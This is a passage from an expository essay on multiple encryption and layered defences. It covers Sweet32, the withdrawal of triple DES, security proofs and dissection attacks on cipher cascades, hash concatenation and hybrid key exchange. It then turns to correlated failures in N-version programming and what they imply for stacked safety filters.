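The attacker can see all the ciphertext, so they learn Pi ⊕ Pj. If they already know one of these plaintext blocks, they can work out the other.

Repeats are likely to appear long before 2^64 blocks have been encrypted, for the same reason that two people in a fairly small group often share a birthday. A set of 2^32 blocks contains about 2^63 pairs, and each pair matches with probability 2^−64, so the chance of at least one match is about 39%. Bhargavan and Leurent (2016) point out in *On the Practical (In-)Security of 64-bit Block Ciphers* that 2^32 blocks is only 32 gigabytes, which a fast connection can carry in less than an hour.

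Cryptographers had known about this for decades, but practitioners tended to dismiss it because each match reveals so little. Bhargavan and Leurent showed that these matches could be enough to take over someone's account on a website. Their attack, Sweet32, targets the session cookie, a secret the browser sends with every request to prove that the user has logged in. A malicious script makes the browser send the same cookie repeatedly, surrounded by text the attacker knows or can predict. The attacker records the encrypted traffic and waits for an encrypted block of the cookie to match an encrypted block of known text.

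Most matches are useless, because only two of the roughly 512 blocks in each request contain the cookie. The attack needs about 2^36.6 blocks, or 785 gigabytes, which should produce around 300 matches. Bhargavan and Leurent estimated that collecting this much triple-DES traffic would take 38 hours. In their *Sweet32* demonstration, they were somewhat lucky and recovered a 16-byte cookie from 610 gigabytes, captured in 30.5 hours.

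About 87% of secure web servers supported triple DES at the time, but browsers and servers usually agreed on a better cipher, so only 1–2% of connections used triple DES. Many servers also closed connections long before an attacker could collect enough data. Bhargavan and Leurent estimated that at least 0.6% of secure web connections were vulnerable. They noted that the attack does not depend on key length and works just as well against triple DES with three independent keys.

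Changing keys often is an effective defence against this attack, though not against Mitchell's, because a match reveals something only if both blocks were encrypted under the same keys. But users have to change keys well before encrypting 2^32 blocks. Bhargavan and Leurent criticised an international standard for treating any number of blocks up to that limit as safe.

### Withdrawal and the move to AES

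The American government had already approved a replacement, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), in November 2001. When NIST (2005) withdrew single DES, it encouraged agencies to use AES, which it described as faster and stronger, but still allowed triple DES for some applications.

NIST then restricted triple DES in stages. According to NIST (2023), its 2012 rules let users encrypt up to 2^32 blocks under one set of three different keys, the point at which a match becomes likely. In 2017, the year after Sweet32, NIST cut the limit to 2^20 blocks, or 8 megabytes, which lowers the chance of a match to about one in 34 million. The 2017 revision also disallowed the two-key form. *Transitioning the Use of Cryptographic Algorithms and Key Lengths* (Barker and Roginsky, 2019) allowed existing applications to keep encrypting with the three-key form until the end of 2023 but barred new ones from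 adopting it.

NIST withdrew the triple-DES standard on 1 January 2024. The notice on the cover of NIST's *Recommendation for the Triple Data Encryption Algorithm (TDEA) Block Cipher* (2017) now states that triple DES is no longer an approved block cipher. People may still use it to decrypt and check data they protected earlier. In a draft revision of their guidance, Barker and Roginsky (2024) list AES as the only block cipher acceptable for new encryption.

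Key length alone does not explain the withdrawal. The same draft still sets the minimum strength for federal use at 112 bits, which is the strength of three-key triple DES against the meet-in-the-middle attack. The government plans to require 128 bits for block ciphers starting in 2031.

AES has keys of 128, 192 or 256 bits and a block of 128 bits. At this block size, a match becomes likely only after about 2^64 blocks, or 256 exabytes. Bhargavan and Leurent cite an estimate that Google stored about 16 exabytes in total. AES is also a single cipher that mixes key material into every round, as Merkle had recommended, so an attacker cannot split it into separately keyed ciphers as they can triple DES.

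## What has been proved about chains of ciphers

The attacks on double and triple DES set an upper limit on the strength of those ciphers, but no lower limit. A better attack might exist, and adding a second cipher might even make the first one weaker. Intuitively, though, a cascade of ciphers should be at least as strong as its strongest member, because an attacker has to get through every cipher in it. Even and Goldreich gave an argument for this in *On the Power of Cascade Ciphers* (1984; full version 1985).

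The argument converts any method of breaking a cascade into a method of breaking each cipher in it. Suppose the cascade applies a cipher C1 and then a cipher C2, and someone has an algorithm that breaks it. Given a few known plaintexts and their ciphertexts, the algorithm finds the plaintext of a new ciphertext. An attacker who wants to break C2 on its own can then do the following:

1. Pick any key for C1.
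2. Decrypt each known C2 plaintext under that key. The cascade would turn the result into the matching C2 ciphertext, so the attacker now has known pairs for the whole cascade.
3. Run the algorithm on these pairs and the new ciphertext.
4. Encrypt the algorithm's answer with C1 under the chosen key, which gives the C2 plaintext.

To break C1 on its own, the attacker similarly picks a key for C2 and encrypts the C1 ciphertexts under it. The algorithm then returns the C1 plaintext. Either attack takes only a few more encryptions than breaking the cascade, so the cascade can't be easier to break than C1 or C2.

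*Cascade Ciphers* (Maurer and Massey, 1993) identified a gap in this argument. The algorithm may rely on what messages are likely to contain, such as English words. In step 2, the attacker gives it real messages decrypted under an arbitrary key, which look like gibberish, so it may fail. The argument therefore covers only attackers who don't use the statistics of the plaintext. Maurer and Massey considered this restriction too severe to be interesting, since most successful attacks in history had exploited those statistics.

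### A four-letter counterexample

They showed that the gap matters with two tiny ciphers. Each encrypts a single letter from A to D and has two equally likely keys, 0 and 1:

| Plaintext letter | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 with key 0 | C | D | A | B |
| C1 with key 1 | C | D | B | A |
| C2 with key 0 | C | D | A | B |
| C2 with key 1 | D | C | A | B |

Suppose the sender only sends A or B, and the attacker knows this. C1 then gives no protection, because it turns A into C and B into D under both keys. C2 gives perfect protection, because it turns either letter into C or D with equal probability, so the attacker learns nothing from the ciphertext.

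When the sender applies C1 and then C2, C1 turns A into C and C2 turns C back into A, whichever keys the sender has chosen. Likewise, B becomes D and then B again. The cascade outputs every message unchanged, although C2 alone would have hidden it perfectly.

An attacker can break this cascade by reading the ciphertext without decrypting it. The method doesn't work against C2 because decrypting an A or a B under C1 gives a C or a D, and the cascade scrambles C and D.

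The order of the ciphers matters. If C2 comes first, A becomes C or D with equal probability, and C1 then turns it into A or B with equal probability. The same is true of B, so the message stays perfectly hidden.

### The importance of being first

Maurer and Massey proved that this is no accident. A cascade is always at least as hard to break as its *first* cipher, even if the attacker knows the plaintext statistics. Their proof imagines a helper who gives the attacker every key in the cascade except the first:

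1. The helper can't make the cascade harder to break, because the attacker is free to ignore the extra keys.
2. With the extra keys, the attacker can convert any ciphertext of the cascade into a ciphertext of the first cipher, and back again. The plaintexts are the same for both, so anything the attacker knows about likely messages is equally useful against both. Breaking the cascade with the helper is therefore the same task as breaking the first cipher with the helper.
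3. The helper is no use against the first cipher alone. The other keys have nothing to do with the first key, so the attacker could have made up some keys and been just as well off.

So breaking the cascade is at least as hard as breaking the first cipher. The proof assumes that converting the ciphertexts takes negligible work, and that the attacker gets them in whole blocks, since half a block can't be converted.

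Only step 3 requires independent keys. If the second key were a copy of the first, the helper would give the attacker the key they are trying to find. Maurer and Massey give the example of an additive stream cipher, which expands its key into a long string of bits, called the keystream, and combines the keystream with the message by exclusive-or. Encrypting twice with the same key cancels the keystream and returns the plaintext.

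Stream ciphers are an exception because they commute, meaning that their order doesn't affect the result. Any of them can therefore count as the first, so if their keys are independent, the cascade is at least as strong as the strongest of them, as intuition suggested. The four-letter ciphers do not commute, so the theorem guarantees that the cascade is at least as strong as C2 only when C2 comes first.

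The distinction hardly matters for triple DES with independent keys. All three stages use the same cipher, so the theorem guarantees that triple DES is at least as strong as single DES. Someone combining two different ciphers should apply the more trusted one first.

The theorem doesn't guarantee any gain, though. Shifting letters along the alphabet also commutes, and two shifts are no stronger than one.

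### Counting queries to an ideal cipher

Even and Goldreich conjectured that the strength of a cascade grows exponentially with the number of ciphers in it, but they despaired of proving this and explained why (Goldreich 1983, *On the Security of Cryptographic Protocols and Cryptosystems*). Anyone can quickly check a guessed set of keys by encrypting the known plaintexts and comparing the results with the known ciphertexts. If P equalled NP, every problem whose solutions are quick to check would also be quick to solve, including finding the keys. So a proof that long cascades take more than polynomial time to break would also prove P ≠ NP, the central conjecture of theoretical computer science.

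Aiello and colleagues avoided this obstacle by counting how often the attacker uses the cipher, instead of how long the attacker computes. They worked in the ideal-cipher model, which goes back to Claude Shannon. In this model, each key selects a scrambling of the blocks at random, independently of every other key. The attacker has unlimited computing power and memory, but can learn about the cipher only by making queries, each of which encrypts or decrypts one block under one key.

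The attacker also has a sealed box that encrypts blocks using either the cascade, with secret random keys, or a random scrambling unrelated to the cipher. The attacker only has to tell which of these is in the box, not find the keys. Their *advantage* is the probability that they say "cascade" when it is one, minus the probability that they say "cascade" when it isn't. An advantage of 0 is no better than guessing, and an advantage of 1 means always being right.

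With a κ-bit key and t queries to the cipher, the advantage is at most

- t / 2^κ against single encryption
- t² / 2^(2κ) against double encryption

The second expression is the square of the first. An attacker who makes 2^45 queries has an advantage of at most 1 in 2,048 against an ideal cipher with DES's key length, and about 1 in 4 million against the doubled version. This was the first proof that a second encryption adds any strength in this model.

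The square arises because the attacker needs both keys. Suppose the attacker runs the meet-in-the-middle attack with only 2^44 first keys and 2^44 second keys. Each set contains the right key with probability 2^−12, so the attack succeeds with probability 2^−24. This is within a factor of four of the limit for 2^45 queries, so no other generic attack (one that would work on any cipher) can do much better.

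So for an attacker with a fixed budget well below 2^56 queries, double encryption makes the chances of success multiply together, as they do for independent filters. But both expressions reach 1 at t = 2^56, so the work needed for near-certain success hardly changes. To reach an advantage of one half, an attacker needs 2^55 queries against single encryption and 2^55.5 against double, a gain of half a bit.

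Double encryption is more useful when an attacker has many targets and needs to break only one. With single encryption, an attacker can use one trial encryption to test a key against every user who has encrypted the same known plaintext, so the chance of finding some user's key grows with the number of users. Hoang and Tessaro show that encrypting twice is a sound and simple way to reduce this danger.

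### Three stages and more

A third encryption helps much more. In 2006, Bellare and Rogaway showed in *The Security of Triple Encryption and a Framework for Code-Based Game-Playing Proofs* that, with DES's key and block sizes, an attacker needs more than 2^78.5 queries for an advantage of one half. The result holds for both encrypt-decrypt-encrypt and three encryptions in a row.

The main part of the proof is a counting argument in which each block is a point and each query is an arrow from one block to another, labelled with a key. The attacker learns almost nothing about the secret keys until three arrows, labelled with those keys in the right order, join into a chain. After q queries, there are q choices for the first arrow and q for the last. The middle arrow must start where the first ends and end where the last starts. Few keys connect any given pair of blocks. At DES sizes, the average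 is one key for every 256 pairs, and the proof uses the fact that even the best-connected pair almost certainly has fewer than 184 keys.

The attacker can therefore form at most about 184q² chains, while there are 2^168 possible key combinations. The chance of having found the right combination stays small until q approaches 2^80, and smaller terms in the full calculation lower this threshold to about 2^78.

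Three years later, Gaži and Maurer's *Cascade Encryption Revisited* identified errors in this proof. An attacker who knows matching plaintexts and ciphertexts can follow a chain to the end of the cascade and continue from the beginning. Bellare and Rogaway had not counted these wrapped-around chains correctly, and Gaži and Maurer showed that an attacker could use one to defeat a step of the proof with three queries. They repaired the proof by counting these chains too, which left the result almost unchanged. They also extended it to longer cascades and showed that a five-stage cascade with DES's key and block sizes is secure up to about 2^83 queries.

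Stefan Lucks's attack on triple DES needs 2^90 encryptions, so the strength of three stages was known only to be between 2^78 and 2^90. In *Triple and Quadruple Encryption*, Mennink and Preneel (2014) improved both the proof and the best attack until they matched, at about 2^88 queries for DES's key and block sizes, for both three and four stages.

Dai and Steinberger (2014), in *Tight security bounds for multiple encryption*, obtained an exact formula for any number of stages. For ℓ stages, κ-bit keys and n-bit blocks, the number of queries is

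2^(κ + min{κ(ℓ′ − 2)/2, n(ℓ′ − 2)/ℓ′})

where ℓ′ is ℓ rounded up to an even number. With 56-bit keys and 64-bit blocks, this gives:

| Stages | 1 or 2 | 3 or 4 | 5 or 6 | 7 or 8 | 15 or 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries needed | 2^56 | 2^88 | 2^98.7 | 2^104 | 2^112 |

Because of the rounding, adding a stage to an odd-length cascade gains nothing by this measure. The gains also shrink as the cascade grows. It takes fifteen stages to reach the 112 bits that double encryption appeared to offer, and no number of stages can exceed 120 bits. With 2^120 encryptions, an attacker can encrypt all 2^64 blocks under all 2^56 keys and so learn the entire cipher.

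### What a proof about ideal ciphers leaves out

The figure of 2^88 for three stages is consistent with the usual rating of triple DES at 112 bits, because the model counts only queries and doesn't count the work of sorting, comparing and storing the results. In Lucks's attack, that other work can far outweigh the encryptions. A lower bound on queries is therefore also a lower bound on the total work, which may be much higher.

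For the same reason, these proofs can't show how the price of memory protects double DES. Aiello and colleagues thought that accounting for memory, or for the difference between parallel and sequential computing, would change the problem so much that their techniques might not apply.

More seriously, the proofs leave out the internal structure of the cipher. DES has a bit-flipping symmetry that would almost never occur in an ideal cipher, and Chris Mitchell used it to halve the work of an attack. Aiello and colleagues said that they had not proved double DES secure, but had shown that a generic attack substantially better than meet-in-the-middle would reveal serious flaws in the apparent randomness of DES. They added that the best known attacks on double and triple DES were generic, so the proofs covered the attacks that mattered most at the time.

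Ron Rivest designed DESX, a variant of DES that needs little extra computation. It combines each block with extra key material before and after a single DES encryption. Joe Kilian and Phillip Rogaway proved that this gives a large effective key length against generic attacks. But DESX is just as vulnerable as DES to differential and linear cryptanalysis, the two main methods that exploit the cipher's structure.

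Maurer and Tessaro, in *Computational Indistinguishability Amplification*, proved a result that doesn't need ideal ciphers. Suppose that no efficient attacker can distinguish a certain cipher from a random scrambling with an advantage greater than δ. Then for a cascade of m such ciphers with independent keys, the advantage is at most about

2^(m−1) × δ^m

If δ is 0.1, the bound is 0.02 for two stages and 0.004 for three. This is very nearly the product rule, and it holds for real ciphers and for attackers who choose their own queries. Because of the extra factor of 2^(m−1), the bound gives no improvement if δ is one half or more. Maurer and Tessaro removed that limitation by adding secret random offsets to the input and output of the cascade.

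Their theorem does not show that double DES is secure. An attacker who can search all 2^56 keys has an advantage close to 1 against single DES, and the product of two such advantages is still close to 1. The theorem is useful for a cipher that is slightly flawed, but not for one whose key the attacker can find by searching.

### Longer chains and limited memory

*Efficient Dissection of Composite Problems* (Dinur, Dunkelman and colleagues, 2012) showed that a fourth DES key gives little of the protection it had seemed to give against anyone without enough memory for a table of 2^112 entries.

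Take a cipher whose keys and blocks are both n bits long. An attacker with memory for 2^n entries could already break three stages in about 2^(2n) steps, but the ordinary meet-in-the-middle attack on four stages takes 2^(3n). The new attack takes only 2^(2n). It uses four known plaintexts, and begins by guessing the block that the first plaintext has become after two of the four encryptions:

1. For each guess, run a meet-in-the-middle attack on the first two stages alone, treating the guessed block as their output. About 2^n pairs of keys fit.
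2. Encrypt the second plaintext under each of these pairs, and store the results in a table with the keys.
3. Run a meet-in-the-middle attack on the last two stages, treating the guessed block as their input. Again about 2^n pairs of keys fit.
4. Decrypt the second ciphertext under each of these pairs, and look up the result in the table. A match gives a candidate for all four keys.
5. Test each candidate on the other two known plaintexts.

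There are 2^n guesses, and each takes about 2^n steps, for a total of about 2^(2n) steps. The attacker can reuse the table for every guess, so memory never exceeds about 2^n entries.

DES doesn't quite fit this description, because its blocks are longer than its keys. The attacker has to try 2^64 guesses for the middle block, and the whole attack takes roughly 2^121 operations. That is still far less than the 2^168 the ordinary attack would take with a table of 2^56 entries. A fourth DES key adds about nine bits against this attacker, rather than 56.

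Dinur and colleagues call their method dissection, and it saves more as the chain gets longer. Dinur, Dunkelman and colleagues, in *Multiple Results on Multiple Encryption*, give the time as 2^(cn) for memory of 2^n, with these values of c:

| Stages | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c for meet-in-the-middle | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
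| c for dissection | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 7 |

The fourth, seventh and eleventh ciphers in a chain add no strength against dissection. Strength still grows exponentially with the chain's length, as Even and Goldreich conjectured, but more slowly than the number of keys suggests.

The attack works because the keys are independent of one another and the cascade encrypts each plaintext separately. An attacker can therefore guess a few keys or intermediate blocks and check whether they are consistent without knowing the rest.

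### Joining two hash functions

Dinur and colleagues describe their result as the counterpart of Antoine Joux's 2004 discovery about hash functions. A hash function has no key and reduces a message of any length to a short fingerprint of n bits. It is collision-resistant if nobody can feasibly find two messages with the same fingerprint. Because of the birthday effect, hashing about 2^(n/2) messages is enough to find such a collision in any hash function, so a 160-bit hash offers at most 80 bits of collision resistance.

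An obvious way to make collisions harder to find is to compute two different hashes, F and G, and concatenate them. If each has 160 bits, the result has 320, and finding a collision should take 2^160 steps instead of 2^80. According to Joux in *Recent advances on iterated hash functions*, the folklore was that concatenation felt risky with two similar functions but should be fine with independent ones. One textbook suggested that one could hope for security on the order of the product of the two hashes' individual security levels.

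Joux, in *Multicollisions in Iterated Hash Functions*, showed that the folklore is wrong for iterated hash functions, the usual kind at the time. An iterated hash function reads the message block by block and updates an internal state after each one. The attacker first finds two blocks, B₁ and B₁′, that take F from its starting state to the same new state. This takes about 2^(n/2) steps. Starting from the new state, the attacker finds another such pair, B₂ and B₂′. There are now four messages with the same F hash, because the attacker can choose either block in each position:

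B₁B₂, B₁B₂′, B₁′B₂, B₁′B₂′

Each further pair doubles the number of messages and takes only another 2^(n/2) steps. After n/2 pairs, the attacker has 2^(n/2) messages that all have the same F hash. By the birthday effect, two of them probably have the same G hash too, so they collide on the joined hash.

With two 160-bit functions, the attacker needs 80 pairs, at 2^80 steps each, and then about 2^80 more steps to find the collision in G. The total is about 2^86 steps, so joining the functions adds six bits of collision resistance instead of 80. Joux estimates that attacking q joined functions of n bits takes about n^(q−1) × 2^(n/2) steps, so a third 160-bit function would raise the total only to about 2^95.

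Only F has to be iterated. The attack works just as well if G is a random oracle, an idealised function that gives every message a random hash. A random oracle is independent of F by definition, so no hidden relationship between the two functions can explain the attack's success. The attacker finds many solutions for F with little extra computation, then searches among them for a solution to G. Hoch and Shamir, in *Breaking the ICE*, later extended the attack to functions that process the same message blocks more than once.

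Joux checked several published schemes that relied on concatenated hashes or on the difficulty of finding many messages with the same hash. To his surprise, the attack failed against all of them, for subtle reasons specific to each design.

### Stacking as insurance

Joining two hashes has another benefit that Joux's attack does not remove. Two messages that collide on the joined hash must collide on both F and G, so if someone finds a quick way to produce collisions in F, the joined hash is still at least as collision-resistant as G. Cryptographers call this kind of construction a combiner, meaning that it stays secure if at least one of its components is secure, even if nobody knows in advance which one. Maurer and Tessaro point out that a combiner does not amplify the security of its components.

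Maurer and Massey had recommended this use of cascades in 1993. No known method produced provably secure ciphers, so they suggested combining a few stream ciphers, each based on a different design principle, instead of using one large cipher based on a single principle. An attacker might then have to find fast solutions to factoring, discrete logarithms and other hard problems all at once. However, the components have to share the available key and computing time, and each still needs a key long enough to resist exhaustive search on its own, for which they suggested 100 bits.

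Whether a combination provides insurance depends on what the attacker is trying to do. Suppose the attacker has the joined hash of a secret message and knows that the message is one of a fairly small set. If a weakness in F lets the attacker work backwards to the message, they need G only to confirm it. Joux notes that in this case the joined hash is no stronger than the *weaker* of the two functions.

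Hybrid key exchange protects against a break in new cryptography. To communicate privately, two computers first have to agree on a secret key over a public network. The older methods depend on problems such as discrete logarithms, which a large quantum computer could solve. Post-quantum methods depend on other problems, many of them about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Nobody knows how to solve these problems quickly even with a quantum computer, but cryptographers have had less time to look for weaknesses. In a hybrid exchange, the two computers run one method of each kind and derive the final key from both results, so an eavesdropper who breaks only one method can't compute the key.

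An attacker can break the hybrid's two methods separately, so the work adds, as it does with double DES. If each method has 128 bits of security, the hybrid has only about 129. The benefit is a lower risk that a mathematical discovery will expose everything. If each method has a 5% chance of being broken by a new attack within twenty years, and the two discoveries are independent, the probabilities multiply, giving a 0.25% chance that both are broken.

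A case from July 2026 suggests that such discoveries are a real possibility even after long scrutiny. HAWK, a lattice-based digital signature scheme, was a candidate in NIST's process for choosing post-quantum standards. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's researchers used an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find an attack that significantly weakens HAWK. Experts had missed the attack in years of review. According to Constantin (2026), in *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms*, it halves HAWK's key strength, and the model found it in 60 hours at a cost of about $100,000.

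The attack exploits a previously unknown symmetry in HAWK's lattice. Recovering a key for HAWK-256, a small version intended as a challenge for codebreakers, took about three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server, according to SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026). No production system was at risk, and the attack doesn't extend to the other signature candidates or to lattice cryptography in general. The finding nevertheless led to HAWK's immediate withdrawal from the competition, according to Developpez.com's *Le modèle d'IA Claude Mythos d'Anthropic met en évidence une faiblesse*.

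The same project produced a faster attack on a version of AES shortened from ten rounds to seven. The model removed a guessing step from an existing meet-in-the-middle attack, making the attack 200 to 800 times as fast. The attack is still impractical, but it exploits the cipher's internal structure, so no proof about ideal ciphers could have ruled it out.

HAWK produces signatures rather than shared keys, so hybrid key exchange would not have protected its users. They could have got similar protection by signing each message with both HAWK and an unrelated scheme, and having recipients reject it unless both signatures were valid. A forger would then have had to break both schemes.

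An older scheme is not always the right partner for a new one. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, reports that unreleased Claude models have found a theoretical attack that slightly weakens the mathematics behind two post-quantum encryption standards. Anthropic says the attack poses no real-world risk to today's security. Unlike the attack on HAWK, it needs a quantum computer, and one powerful enough to run it could almost certainly break the older half of a hybrid too. Because both halves would fail against an attacker with such a machine, a user would do better to pair the new scheme with another post-quantum scheme built on different mathematics.

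## Independent keys, independent errors and shared failure modes

The two halves of a hybrid key exchange can have separately chosen secrets and use unrelated mathematics, yet the same quantum computer can break both. Whether they are independent depends on which of three meanings is intended. Secrets are independent if each is chosen at random, without regard to the others. Errors are independent, as the product rule requires, if a miss by one layer doesn't make a miss by the next more likely. People also call mechanisms independent because they look different, for instance because they run different code or come from different companies.

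Independent secrets, different mechanisms and independent failures do not guarantee one another. Double DES with two randomly chosen keys has independent secrets, but both stages use the same mechanism, so a mathematical shortcut through DES would weaken both. Two smoke detectors of the same model have identical mechanisms and no secrets, but their failures are independent if they fail only when their batteries run out, at unrelated times. Two different ciphers that take their keys from one password have different mechanisms, but anyone who guesses the password can undo both.

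Software engineers ran into this problem with N-version programming. Separate teams write the same program from the same specification, a computer runs all the versions on each input, and the majority answer wins. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, complain that writers on the subject use "independent" too freely, often meaning only that the teams did not talk to each other. The hope is that separate teams will write different programs, which will fail on different inputs. The extra versions protect against errors only if they do fail on different inputs, and neither separate teams nor different programs guarantee that.

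### The correlation between two layers

We can measure how much two layers' errors overlap by scoring each layer 1 on a harmful case it misses and 0 on one it stops. Each layer's average score is its miss rate, p₁ or p₂. The average product of the two scores is the joint miss rate, which equals p₁p₂ plus the covariance of the scores. Littlewood and colleagues give this formula for a pair of programs.

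The covariance is the correlation φ times the two standard deviations, and a score of 0 or 1 with average p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). So for two layers that face the same cases,

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If φ is zero, this is the product rule. If each layer misses a tenth of harmful cases and φ is 0.43, the square root is 0.09 and the joint miss rate is

0.1 × 0.1 + 0.43 × 0.09 = 0.0487

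or about 4.9% instead of 1%. The second layer misses nearly half of what the first one let through, although it misses only a tenth of harmful cases overall. It adds about 1 bit of protection instead of 3.3.

The same correlation makes the product rule more misleading as the layers get better:

| Miss rate of each layer | Joint miss rate if φ = 0 | Joint miss rate if φ = 0.43 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 4.9% |
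| 1% | 0.01% | 0.44% |
| 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.043% |

In the last row, the product rule underestimates the overlap by a factor of 430, because the product shrinks with the square of the miss rate, while the overlap shrinks only in proportion to it.

The value of φ can also be modest when the layers' misses overlap completely, if their miss rates differ. If one layer misses 10% of cases and another misses 1%, φ cannot exceed about 0.30. It reaches that value when the weaker layer misses everything the stronger one misses, and so adds no protection.

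With three or more layers, pairwise correlations are not enough to determine the joint miss rate. Suppose two layers each miss half of all cases, independently, and a third layer misses exactly those cases that the other two both miss or both stop. Every pair of layers is uncorrelated, but all three miss a quarter of the cases together, instead of the eighth the product rule predicts. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, doubted for a related reason that a single correlation coefficient could describe a set of programs. The chance that programs fail together probably varies from input to input, and they built their model around this variation.

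### Shared difficulty

Eckhardt and Lee imagine a large population of programs, written by different programmers to the same specification. The proportion of these programs that fail on input x, θ(x), measures how hard x is. They then pick two of the programs at random.

On any particular input, the two programs fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(x)². To get the joint failure rate over all inputs, one averages θ², and the result is larger than the square of the average θ:

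E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if θ is the same for practically every input. Two separately written programs therefore fail independently, on average, only if all inputs are equally hard. Randomly chosen cipher keys meet this condition by design, because every key is equally hard to guess. Eckhardt and Lee thought most software would not.

They illustrate the effect with two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another with probability 0.6. If someone chooses the condition at random, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability (0.16 + 0.36)/2 = 0.26 instead of 0.25, because the same condition affects both coins even though neither affects the other.

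With safety layers, the gap can be far wider. Suppose a tenth of harmful requests are hard and every layer misses 90% of those. If each layer's overall miss rate is 10%, it must miss only about 1.1% of the easier requests. Two layers then jointly miss

0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.011² ≈ 0.081

or about 8%, which corresponds to a φ of 0.79. Ten layers still miss about 3.5%, because 0.1 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.035. The product rule predicts one in ten billion.

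The layers in this example err independently on any given request. But a request that gets past the first layer has a 90% chance of being a hard one, so it will probably get past the next layer too. Each further layer stops only a tenth of the remaining hard requests. It would take 22 such layers to reach the 1% that the product rule gives for two.

Eckhardt and Lee calculated how well a majority vote works when programs tend to fail on the same inputs. In one of their hypothetical populations, 98.98% of inputs cause no program to fail, and the average program fails on two inputs in 10,000. A vote among five of these programs fails about 1/100 as often as a single program. If the programs failed independently, it would fail less than 1/100,000 as often. Getting below one failure in a billion takes seventeen programs, whereas five would be enough if failures were independent.

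Adding programs can make a vote worse. If more than half of the population of programs fails on some input, a larger vote is more likely to get that input wrong. Layers that each have a veto avoid this problem because a new layer cannot let through anything the others would stop, although it does add false refusals.

The formula describes an average over all the programs that people might have written, and a particular pair may do much better or worse. Littlewood and colleagues give an example with five possible inputs and four possible programs. Two programs picked at random both fail on 0.37% of the inputs that occur in use, about 110 times as often as independence predicts. But one pair never fails together, while another pair fails on exactly the same inputs. A team with two of these programs would have to test them to find out how often they fail together.

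### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In 1986, a year after Eckhardt and Lee's model, Knight and Leveson described the best-known test of independence in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program to the same specification. Each of the 27 programs had to read simulated radar data, check fifteen mostly geometric conditions, and decide whether to launch a missile interceptor.

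The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, but could consult any reference books. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson used a different set of tests for each program so that testing would not remove the same faults from all of them.

They then ran all 27 programs on a million randomly generated inputs. Each program produced 241 results per input, which they compared with those of a separate program that had already been through several million tests. Any discrepancy counted as a failure.

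Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If they had failed independently at the same individual rates, this would have happened on about 126. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, so Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence.

The larger coincidences are even harder to attribute to chance. Three or more programs failed together on 704 inputs, when fewer than one would be expected if failures were independent. Eight programs failed on two of those inputs. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and a particular California program also failed on all of them, although fewer than one shared failure would be expected by chance.

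Some of these failures came from mistakes that several students made separately. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the programs' limited precision. More than one student checked whether three points lie on a straight line by testing whether the angle at one of them is zero, and forgot that it can also be 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson attributed these mistakes to gaps in the students' understanding of geometry and numerical analysis, not to the specification. About half of the faults they found involved two or more programs.

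Redundancy still helped a great deal. The average program failed on about 0.07% of inputs, while a majority vote among three failed on about 0.004%, averaged over all possible trios. That is roughly a 17-fold reduction, but if the programs had failed independently, the rate would have been about 0.0001%. Littlewood and colleagues point out that some trios were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

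Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result applied to one problem and might or might not hold for others. It showed that N-version programming may be less reliable than the independence assumption predicts, but not that the method fails to work.

### The argument over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who advocated N-version programming, and three of his former students repeatedly attacked the experiment. Knight and Leveson quote and answer their objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

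Avizienis blamed the result on a "casual programming process". Knight and Leveson replied that their programs had failed much less often than those in the UCLA experiments that published failure rates. The critics also thought 200 acceptance tests were too few. Knight and Leveson answered that the students had already tested their own programs, and that the 200 tests only checked whether each program was fit for the experiment.

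Avizienis and Michael Lyu pointed to a later UCLA study, in which six teams wrote flight-control software under stricter rules. Among the 82 faults that the teams removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical. Knight and Leveson replied that identical faults are the wrong thing to count, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They found no statistical test of independence in the UCLA study. They also argued that its specification, which was 64 pages long compared with six for their own, dictated algorithms and data structures and so left the teams little room to differ.

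The strongest part of the reply is a replication by a NASA team that included John Kelly, one of the critics. The team collected the same kind of data from 20 programs written at four universities and also found that the programs did not fail independently.

Another critic, Mark Joseph, objected to the definition of failure. If two programs fail on the same input but give different wrong answers, the voter can detect the disagreement, so the system need not act on a wrong answer. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no answer when it needs one has also failed. Joseph's objection holds where stopping is safe. Swedish railways, for example, ran two signalling programs and switched the signals to red if the programs disagreed. The objection doesn't apply to safety filters, because they either stop a request or let it through, so two filters that both miss a request have given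 the same wrong answer.

Critics fairly object that the programmers were students and the programs were small, and Knight and Leveson acknowledged that all the university experiments had such limits. The correlation between failures may therefore be larger or smaller in other settings, but these limits give no reason to expect it to be zero. The only student with more than ten years of professional programming experience made faults that caused failures on the same inputs as the faults of a student with none. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, reports that researchers in two 2026 preprints repeated the experiment with AI coding agents and again found that many failures coincided.

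### Deliberately different methods

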